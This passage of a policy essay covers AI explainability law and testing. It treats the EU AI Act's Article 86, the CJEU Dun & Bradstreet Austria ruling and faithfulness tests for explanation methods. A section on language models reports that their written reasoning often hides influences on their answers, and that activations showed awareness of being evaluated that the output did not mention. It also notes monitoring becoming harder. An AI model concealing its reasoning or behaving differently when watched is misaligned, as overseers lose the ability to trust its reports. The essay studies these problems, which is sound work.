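| Articles 13 and 14 and Annex IV, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Not changed directly |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The postponed duties also include the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system on them, so few people would know that they could ask for an explanation.

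Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank put its model into service in November 2027 and never redesigned it, the bank could argue that it never owed anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

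Guidance from the Commission could settle some of these questions. The Act requires it to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the transparency and oversight duties. The Omnibus added the deployer's duties in Article 26 to this list, but the list doesn't include Article 86. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, deal with Article 50, which covers duties such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, and don't cover how a bank should explain a refusal.

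In the meantime, Austria's social affairs ministry has commissioned two manuals from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) includes advice for companies on answering a request under Article 86, and its companion is for consumers.

### A refused phone contract

The GDPR's duties already apply, and an Austrian case shows how courts enforce them. A mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman the courts call CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had found her not creditworthy enough.

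CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court and argued that its trade secrets entitled it to provide nothing more. It had already sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not enable her to understand how D&B had arrived at the score.

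D&B provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that the score D&B had sent her indicated very good credit standing, even though the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The administrative court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR required. The Court of Justice gave its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025.

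### What the GDPR entitled CK to

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. For years, lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears in a recital and not in the article itself. The Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 does give people a right to an explanation, and called it a "genuine right".

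The Court reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their rights under Article 22, which lets them express their point of view on a fully automated decision and contest it. To do either effectively, they need to understand the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that CK could require D&B to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form.

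The Court also compared the word "meaningful" across language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the English and German words can suggest both that information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court treated these senses as complementary. The ruling also requires a description of what the company "actually applied", so it covers faithfulness as well as usefulness and comprehensibility.

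Under the GDPR, a company must explain its system even if the system is complex. A bank that chooses an opaque model for automated refusals, for example, still has to explain those refusals. This duty is stricter than the 2019 guidelines, which required explanations only "to the extent possible".

### Neither a formula nor a vague description

An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended that D&B give CK the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended that D&B supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

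The Court of Justice, by contrast, ruled that a company does not meet its duty to explain merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Most people could not use either to contest a refusal.

D&B's actual answer had the opposite fault. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it did not tell CK how her own data had led to the result. It also seemed to be wrong. An invented calculation shows why the contradiction mattered. Suppose D&B gave CK 90 points for one factor, 80 for another and 25 for a third, with a pass mark of 50. If the factors counted equally, CK would average 65 and get the contract. If the third factor counted for 80% and the others for 10% each, she would score 9 + 8 + 20 = 37 and be refused, and a letter citing equal weighting would misstate how the company had reached its decision.

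The Court held that if the Vienna court confirmed the discrepancy, D&B would have to explain it, including how it reached the result it sent to the phone company. CK was also entitled to see the credit profile behind the refusal.

### What would have changed the result

The Court suggested that, for a credit assessment like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient for the company to explain how far different personal data "would have led to a different result". This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court does not use the term.

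An expert can check a counterfactual about missed payments by changing the number of missed payments in the applicant's file, rerunning the model and seeing whether it approves the loan. This works even for a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret.

But a true counterfactual can conceal an important factor in the decision. Suppose the invented bank also subtracts 10 points from every resident of a certain district, including the applicant, who now scores 10 instead of 20. The bank tells the applicant that the application would have succeeded with no missed payments. This is true, because the score would have been 55, but it does not reveal the district penalty.

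Under the ruling, the company's explanation must also let people understand which of their personal data it used in the decision. If the bank lists the address among the data, the applicant has a reason to ask what it was for. A counterfactual on its own may therefore not be enough, although the Court did not explain how the two statements fit together.

### How courts weigh trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. The right of access has limits, and companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their secrets. The balance between the two depends on the case, but the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information.

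A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but no more than the person needs for an effective remedy.

Even short explanations can reveal a simple rule, so the conflict is real. Suppose the refused applicant knows that the score was 20 and the pass mark 50. The bank gives three counterfactuals, each of which would have brought the score to exactly 50: two fewer missed payments, three more years in the job, or 6 thousand more in savings. If the applicant knows that each unit always counts the same, the gap of 30 points reveals every weight:

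30 ÷ 2 = 15 points for a missed payment

30 ÷ 3 = 10 points for a year in the job

30 ÷ 6 = 5 points for a thousand in savings

The applicant can then work backwards to the 40 starting points. A court could reasonably let the bank give just one counterfactual and name the other factors without numbers. The bank would have a weaker case for secrecy if it used a large neural network.

### What a court can check

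D&B could have answered yes to ALTAI's question about explaining decisions to users, because it had sent CK a plain explanation. People surveyed might even have found the phrase "equal weighting" easy to understand. A court found the apparent contradiction by comparing that explanation with the result the phone company had used.

A court can also order a company to produce the real formula and the data it entered, and can appoint an expert to recalculate the score. It can examine other people's results in confidence to check whether the company applied the same rule to them. If two people with identical data score 65 and 37, and the company claims to have used only those data, the claimed rule must be incomplete or false. Organisations that assess themselves by questionnaire face no comparable check.

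Courts are slow and see few cases. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had found D&B in breach. The dispute was over a contract worth €10 a month, and most people would have given up. A false explanation that nobody challenges will remain in use, whereas a routine test by the company or an auditor could catch it before thousands of people receive it.

Data protection authorities can fill part of that gap. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can demand any information they need for their work, so an authority could examine a sample of a company's explanations without waiting for someone to sue.

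### What the Court left unsettled

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. The Court of Justice confirmed that people may check whether their personal data are correct, and that the explanation has to describe what the company actually did. It did not rule that the explanation must include enough information to prove this. Its procedure for confidential checks applies when a company claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, so a company that sends a false explanation without making such a claim may never trigger it.

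The ruling also doesn't settle how faithful a simplified explanation has to be, though any concise account of a large model will leave something out. If a bank's letters name two factors that together account for 70% of the difference between an applicant's score and the average, a judge would have to decide whether they describe the principles "actually applied". The Court gave no threshold or method for measuring what the letters omit.

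It also did not decide how to choose between counterfactuals. A bank could tell an applicant that saving another 6,000 would be enough, or that saving another 4,000 and staying in the job for one more year would be enough. Both statements would be true, but one may be much easier to act on.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law, and national courts apply it. The Court therefore told the Vienna court what kind of explanation could be sufficient, but left it to decide exactly what D&B had to tell CK.

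### Does Article 86 add anything to data protection law?

Legal scholars disagree about the value of the AI Act's right to an explanation (Article 86). An AlgoSoc commentary from April 2024 called it a welcome addition, though its title suggests that AlgoSoc saw the right as only relatively important. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, finds that Article 86 has innovative potential but also structural weaknesses, particularly in enforceability and accountability. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, a Polish paper, examines how Article 86 relates to the GDPR's rule on automated decisions and what risks may arise when people use the new right.

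The best argument that Article 86 of the AI Act adds something to the GDPR concerns decisions in which a person takes part. The GDPR's rule covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a bank might avoid it by having a loan officer make the final decision. Article 86 requires only that the bank based its decision on the system's output. The explanation must also cover the main elements of the whole decision, which could include the officer's own reasons.

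Two Court of Justice rulings make Article 86 a smaller addition than it appears. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions therefore still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision but almost always follows the score. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* then confirmed that the GDPR includes a right to an explanation. Since Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, it covers fewer cases the more broadly courts interpret the GDPR.

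Recital 171 (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* page) may narrow Article 86 further because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. If courts adopt that reading, a decision that rests mainly on a score may differ little from one that draws strongly on it. If they follow the article's wording, Article 86 would also cover decisions in which the score was one substantial consideration among several.

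The invented bank could face the following situations once the high-risk rules apply.

| How the bank decides | GDPR right to an explanation | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A learned model refuses the loan with no human review | Yes | Adds little, because the GDPR already provides the right |
| An officer follows the model's score in almost every case | Probably | Probably adds little |
| An officer weighs the score against an interview and other evidence | Probably not | Perhaps, depending on whether the score must be the main basis |
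| A computer applies a points table written entirely by staff | Yes | Probably not, because the table may not count as AI |

The last case arises because the AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The GDPR covers automated decisions about people regardless of the technology. This approach is close to Robbins's view that the need for an explanation depends on the decision.

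Article 86 may also give people another organisation to ask for an explanation. In CK's case, D&B calculated the score but the phone company refused the contract. Under Article 86, the phone company would have to explain what part the score played in its decision, which D&B might not know. Because of the rule against overlap, whether this duty applies will depend on how much the GDPR already requires of the phone company.

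The criticism about enforcement is well founded. A company that breaches the GDPR's right of access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act's main list of breaches subject to fines does not include Article 86, so each member state usually sets the penalty. The Omnibus provides for fines under any applicable article, but only for the limited group of systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly.

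## How explanations can be tested, and what the tests show

The AI Act requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but contains no test for either quality, and the European standards that might supply one are unfinished. But researchers already have tests. By the end of 2018, before the EU's expert group finished its guidelines, they had published two of the main checks on faithfulness, the deletion test and the randomisation test.

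### Deleting the inputs an explanation names

If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs that mattered most, changing those inputs should affect the output more than changing others. In a deletion test, the tester replaces inputs with neutral values, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records how much the output has changed after each step. In an insertion test, the tester starts with neutral values everywhere and restores the real ones, most important first, to see how quickly the original output returns.

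The refused applicant at the invented bank scored 20, and the feature attribution ranked missed payments first, then years in the job, then savings. If a tester replaces these inputs in that order with the average applicant's values, the score rises to 50, 70 and 80. These scores are 30, 50 and 60 points above the original, an average rise of 46.7. Replacing the inputs in random order would give a rise of 40 on average, so the explanation does better than chance. But an explanation that wrongly ranked savings above years in the job would also beat chance, with an average rise of 43.3.

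*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies this comparison with random order to a model that predicts sales. Masking the positions the explanation ranked highest changed the forecast much faster than masking positions at random. The difference was statistically significant in all five repeats, each with a different random draw of background data. This is good evidence that the explanations contained real information about the model, though not that every ranking was right.

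The result of a deletion test depends heavily on what replaces the deleted input. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. They varied only the replacement for the deleted pixels, which might be zeros, an average value, random noise or a shuffled piece of the same picture. The methods' ranking changed with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a replacement that suits it.

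Picard and colleagues prove that the problem arises even for linear models, such as the bank's points table. If the tester replaces inputs with zero, one of the best-scoring methods multiplies each weight by the input's value. If the tester adds random noise instead, the best-scoring methods use only the weights. For an applicant with 10 years in the job and one missed payment, multiplying ranks years in the job higher, by 100 points to 15. Using only the weights ranks missed payments higher, because each one counts for 15 points and each year for only 10.

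The choice of replacement value could decide whether a refusal letter passes. Suppose the bank's letter names missed payments as the main reason. If the tester changes the applicant's three missed payments to none, the score rises from 20 to 65 and the letter passes. But the typical figure for people who only just qualify is also three, so if the tester uses that instead, the score doesn't change and the letter fails. A regulator that required a deletion test would therefore also have to specify the replacement value.

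Replacing inputs can also create cases unlike anything the model met in training. If a tester gives a 20-year-old applicant the average career length of 15 years, the model's score for that impossible person reveals little about how it treats real ones. Picard and colleagues found that, in images, the replacements that removed the most information also produced the least natural pictures. Insertion tests ranked methods more consistently across 11 replacements, but 80% of their score came while the pictures were still far from natural, so that consistency is weak evidence that the rankings are right. Picard and colleagues designed a replacement image for each model that leaves one of the model's last internal layers inactive. This improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping pictures natural, but a standard based on it would need a different replacement for every model.

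### Randomising the model

A randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. The tester replaces the numbers the model learned in training with random ones and produces the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot have described what the model learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to several popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image. They used three types of neural network, with images ranging from handwritten digits to everyday photographs. In one version, they progressively randomised each network's layers, starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the original. In another, they randomised a single layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

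They also randomly shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. An explanation of how images relate to their correct labels should look very different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. Gradients measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM uses similar information from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without a trained model. People may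 find such a map convincing because it traces the bird they can see in the photograph.

Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. After the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map, but the positive and negative signs had become unrelated to those in the original map. A viewer who looked only at the outline would have missed this, which is why Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye.

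A bank's refusal letters could fail in the same way. Suppose its explanation tool names whatever is most unusual in an applicant's file. Most people have few missed payments, so an applicant with many stands out, and the tool often gives missed payments as the reason for refusal. The letters look sensible, but they would be exactly the same if the bank scrambled its scoring model.

Later research made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the researchers used specially designed pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues covered parts of an image and measured the effect on the model's output. Guided Backpropagation did much better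 than several gradient methods on this measure. Both tests are reasonable ways to assess faithfulness, but they ranked the same methods in nearly opposite orders.

Binder and colleagues give two reasons. First, the test favours noisy methods, because a map of pure random noise looks completely different each time and so gets an excellent score. Second, a faithful map should sometimes keep part of its structure. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers receive no information about it. Randomising the upper layers cannot make the lake important, so a faithful map will still leave it blank.

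The randomisation test is probably most useful for rejecting bad methods when the result is clear. An explanation that stays the same when the model's output has changed completely needs a strong justification. But a high score does not show that one method is better than another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still give people nothing useful for their task.

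### How well a simpler rule imitates the model

Some explanation tools build a surrogate, a simple, readable model that imitates a complicated one. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models agree. Suppose a lender uses a neural network and explains it with a short rule that refuses anyone with at least two missed payments and less than 2,000 in savings. A tester runs the network and the rule on 100 applicants.

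| | Rule approves | Rule refuses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network approves 80 | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Network refuses 20 | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| All 100 applicants | 88 | 12 | 92% |

The lender can truthfully report fidelity of 92%. But explanations matter most to the people who are refused, and the rule agrees with the network on only 12 of those 20. The other 8 would have received loans under the rule, so the rule cannot explain why the network turned them down. If the lender tells them in a letter that the reasons were missed payments and low savings, it will be wrong.

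A rule that approved everybody would agree with the network 80% of the time without explaining any refusals. The lender could also report that the network refuses 100% of the applicants whom the lender's rule refuses. The figures 100%, 92% and 60% are all correct for this rule, so a reader needs to know which cases the lender counted.

The number of refusals tested also matters. With only 20, the 95% confidence interval around the figure of 60% runs from about 39% to 78%. If the rule matched 120 of 200 refusals, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. A lender that approves most applications should therefore test extra refusals instead of drawing applicants at random.

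Rudin argued that two models can reach the same results in different ways, so even perfect agreement between them would not test the reasons for those results. The tester would still have to change details in some files and see whether both models respond in the same way.

### Methods that disagree

Two common explanation tools can give different reasons for the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed encountered such disagreements in their daily work. They also developed ways to measure disagreement, such as calculating the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations have in common. If one tool lists missed payments and years in the job as its top two reasons, and another lists missed payments and savings, the overlap is 50%.

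This is a practical problem for a lender that must state its principal reasons, because it has no obvious basis for choosing one tool over another. People can also manipulate explanations to hide what a model relies on.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation tools agree about them more often, with a setting that controls how much disagreement remains. This could make the tools' output easier to use, but two tools can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is reassuring only if the tools could have failed independently. For example, if both ignore how missed payments and savings interact, neither will correctly explain a decision that depends on the combination.

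### Whether explanations improve decisions

None of these checks involves a person reading the explanation. DARPA's studies had already shown that people may like explanations that don't help them make better decisions. Two controlled studies published in 2021 give clearer evidence of how explanations can fail.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran a series of experiments with about 3,800 participants and published their plans in advance. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two or eight facts about each apartment, and whether participants could see its weights. All versions of the model made the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what they could see.

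People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at working out what it would predict, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not find that these people followed its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its weights were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

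This result matters because the displayed weights were completely faithful. Rudin and NIST's Playbook recommend readable models, which avoid the risk of a false explanation, but the experiment shows that such models still need testing with users. The participants were not professional estate agents, though, and a trained loan officer who used the same points table every day might find it much less distracting.

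Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied tasks in which people and an AI system were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test. Working with the AI improved their results, but adding explanations helped no more than showing how confident the system was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

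An overall accuracy figure can hide that change. Suppose a lending model is right about 80 of 100 applicants. Without explanations, officers follow 68 of its correct decisions and override 8 of its 20 wrong ones, so they make 76 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow 72 of the correct decisions but override only 4 of the wrong ones, which also adds up to 76. Their accuracy is the same, but they catch half as many of the model's mistakes. If most of those mistakes are wrongful refusals, applicants bear the loss.

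Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to that result. The average covers many kinds of task, so explanations could still help in a particular job, but a government cannot assume they do unless someone has measured the benefit.

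Measuring people's trust in a system is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In its comments on NIST's draft principles, the Center for Data Innovation (2020) described a German-led study of 327 people who used systems for detecting offensive tweets. People generally trusted a more accurate system more, but the accuracy of the explanations had a more complicated effect on trust. A rise in trust therefore does not show that the explanations were faithful.

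### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, and many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text in the same way as any other, so researchers have to test whether it reflects what led the model to its answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the switch. In those cases, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

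The design works because the researchers planted the cause themselves. A bank could do the same by adding an irrelevant note to some loan files, for example that a branch manager dislikes the applicant, and, whenever the note changed a decision, checking whether the model's stated reasons include it. The test covers only the influences that somebody thought to plant. A model's stated reasons may include the manager's note and still leave out the effect of the applicant's address.

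Both models are now old, but written reasoning is still not dependable in newer ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. This ability lets a model do more of its work where a reader can't follow it. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

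The alternative is to examine what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as difficult to understand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates them into words. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together and reward accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

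When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated, although its written output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to behave badly. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

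But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable. The second copy might reconstruct the numbers from three accurate phrases in a description and ignore a fourth that is false. A reader could not tell which phrase was false. The descriptions can give investigators ideas to check by other means, but a lender could not yet base a refusal letter on them. The method also needs access to a model's activations, which a bank that uses a closed commercial model may not have.

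The two best-known industrial teams in this field have scaled back their goal of explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to specific, measurable problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had hoped to break models down into understandable parts and show how those parts produce behaviour. It now concentrates on safety work that can produce useful results within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors that rely on translating activations into text, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

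Developers can often learn something true about why a language model behaved as it did, but they cannot give a complete account on demand. A government rule that required a complete account would either exclude these models or encourage fluent text that nobody had checked. It would be easier to comply honestly with a rule that required specific tests, such as planting an influence and checking whether the explanation reveals it.

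### What reviewers found in policy and research

In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) compared official documents on explainability from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. They found that governments often relied on coarse notions of explanation and treated it mainly as a way to manage risk, with less attention to how it could help the people affected. Many documents did not specify the purpose or type of explanation. It was also unclear whether "end-users" meant the users of a system or everyone who reads its explanations.

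The United Kingdom had gone furthest in giving practical advice. In 2020 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining Decisions with AI*, with separate parts for compliance staff, technical teams and managers. Nannini and colleagues call it the first comprehensive technical report on the subject from any government, but add that neither it nor NIST's research had yet led to standards organisations could act on.

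They also warn that if providers decide for themselves what counts as a sufficient explanation, those with little interest in explainability may choose whatever is easiest. A company could highlight the parts of a system that look good and describe the rest vaguely, without telling people what they could do about a decision. Companies also have a reason to be vague, because a customer could use a precise explanation as evidence in court.

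Nannini and colleagues argued that Article 13 of the draft EU AI Act left too much to the provider, and their criticism still largely applies to the final Act.

Researchers have not set companies a good example of how to test explanations. In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed studies of explainable recommendation systems. It chose research papers partly because developers do not always publish their own evaluations. The review distinguishes tests of correctness, which check whether a system meets its designers' specifications, from tests of effectiveness, which check whether it works as intended in the real world.

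The papers focused heavily on correctness. Case studies appeared in 88% of them and comparisons between systems in 63%, while only 19% used surveys and 4% tested a system in operation; a paper could use more than one approach (Werner, 2025, *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*). A typical case study might show that a film recommendation came with a sensible-looking reason, but that would not establish that viewers chose better films.

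Explanations are easy to test with users of recommendation systems, since a bad film recommendation does little harm and companies have many customers, so it is discouraging that so few researchers ran such tests. CSET cautions that its results may not carry over to other fields or to developers' own practice. CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"* advises governments to invest in standards for evaluating AI and in people who can judge whether an evaluation suits its context.

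### AI Verify

Singapore's government goes further than the EU or NIST by supplying software that produces explanations. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a testing framework and toolkit called AI Verify in 2022 and released the software publicly in 2023. For most of the framework's 11 principles, a company answers questions about its procedures and provides documents as evidence. For fairness, robustness and explainability, it can also run technical tests on its model.

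The explainability test uses SHAP, the tool based on Shapley values, and the results go into a report. A company can run the whole toolkit on its own computers without handing over its model or data. The original toolkit was designed for models that classify things or predict numbers. Singapore later released a separate one, Project Moonshot, for language models.

When a report names the method, a customer who reads it knows how the company produced its explanation, and an auditor with access to the same model and data can repeat the calculation. If two lenders run AI Verify with the same settings and similar test data, their results are also easier to compare. A company completing the EU's assessment list does not have to name a method when it says that it explains its decisions.

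The report does not establish that the explanation is good, because running SHAP produces an explanation without checking it. Checking it requires a test such as deletion or randomisation. The SHAP result also depends on which applicants the company uses for comparison, as the refused loan showed. A ranking of inputs across all applicants may not fit an individual either. Savings might matter most on average even if missed payments decided this refusal.

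The calculation also involves no readers, so it doesn't test whether a loan officer would understand the chart or whether an applicant would ever see it. AI Verify sets no pass mark for explainability, and Singapore does not present a completed report as a guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. A lender can properly claim only that it ran a known method and recorded the result.

### The argument over fixed metrics

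Governments could go further than Singapore and fix both the test and the score an explanation must reach. Fixed metrics would let customers compare suppliers and give an authority a definite standard to enforce. They would also remove the discretion that worries Nannini and colleagues. A company that can choose between fidelity figures of 60%, 92% and 100% for the same rule will probably report one of the higher two.

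Nannini and colleagues doubt that a complete standard for explainability can be written yet. Researchers still disagree about what makes an explanation good, and the answer varies with the reader and the purpose. Most research concerns deep learning, although many organisations rely on older kinds of model. The technical results support this caution. Picard and colleagues found that changing what replaces the deleted parts of an input changes which method scores best in a deletion test, and Binder and colleagues found that two kinds of test favour different methods. If a government had made the randomisation test its only standard in 2018, it would have favoured methods that produce noisy explanations.

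Companies could also learn to meet the metric without improving their explanations. Suppose a regulator requires 95% fidelity, and the lender's rule agrees with its network on every approval but only 60% of refusals. If the lender tests 380 approvals and 20 refusals, the rule agrees with the network on 380 + 12 = 392 of 400 cases. It passes with 98%, although the letters to refused applicants are as unreliable as before.

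Researchers already build explanation methods around such scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises explanations directly for the combined result of insertion and deletion tests. This is legitimate, since optimising for a good measure of faithfulness may well make a method more faithful. But a high score on that measure is then weaker evidence than a high score on one the designers did not use, so the paper also varies how it alters images and runs a randomisation test.

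Self-chosen tests are even easier to game than fixed ones, which weakens the objection that fixed tests can be gamed. A regulator can make a fixed test harder to game by having an independent auditor choose the cases and keep them secret until the test. It can also require separate results for approvals and refusals. These precautions would have revealed that the lender's 98% figure was misleading.

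The argument that it is too early to fix metrics is stronger, but it applies mainly to pass marks and to any single measure of faithfulness. If the factor a letter names had no effect on the score under any reasonable replacement value, a deletion test can show that the letter is wrong, even if the best replacement value is unsettled. Without a general theory of explanation, evaluators can still count how many planted errors loan officers catch.

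Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose evaluating the components of an explanation system separately as well as assessing the system in its intended use. A software supplier could test whether its tool describes models faithfully, and publish the replacements and cases it used. Each bank would then test whether its own officers and applicants can use the results. Banks would not have to repeat the supplier's technical work, but they would still need their own tests, because a tool that helps engineers find faults may also lead a loan officer to approve the model's mistakes.
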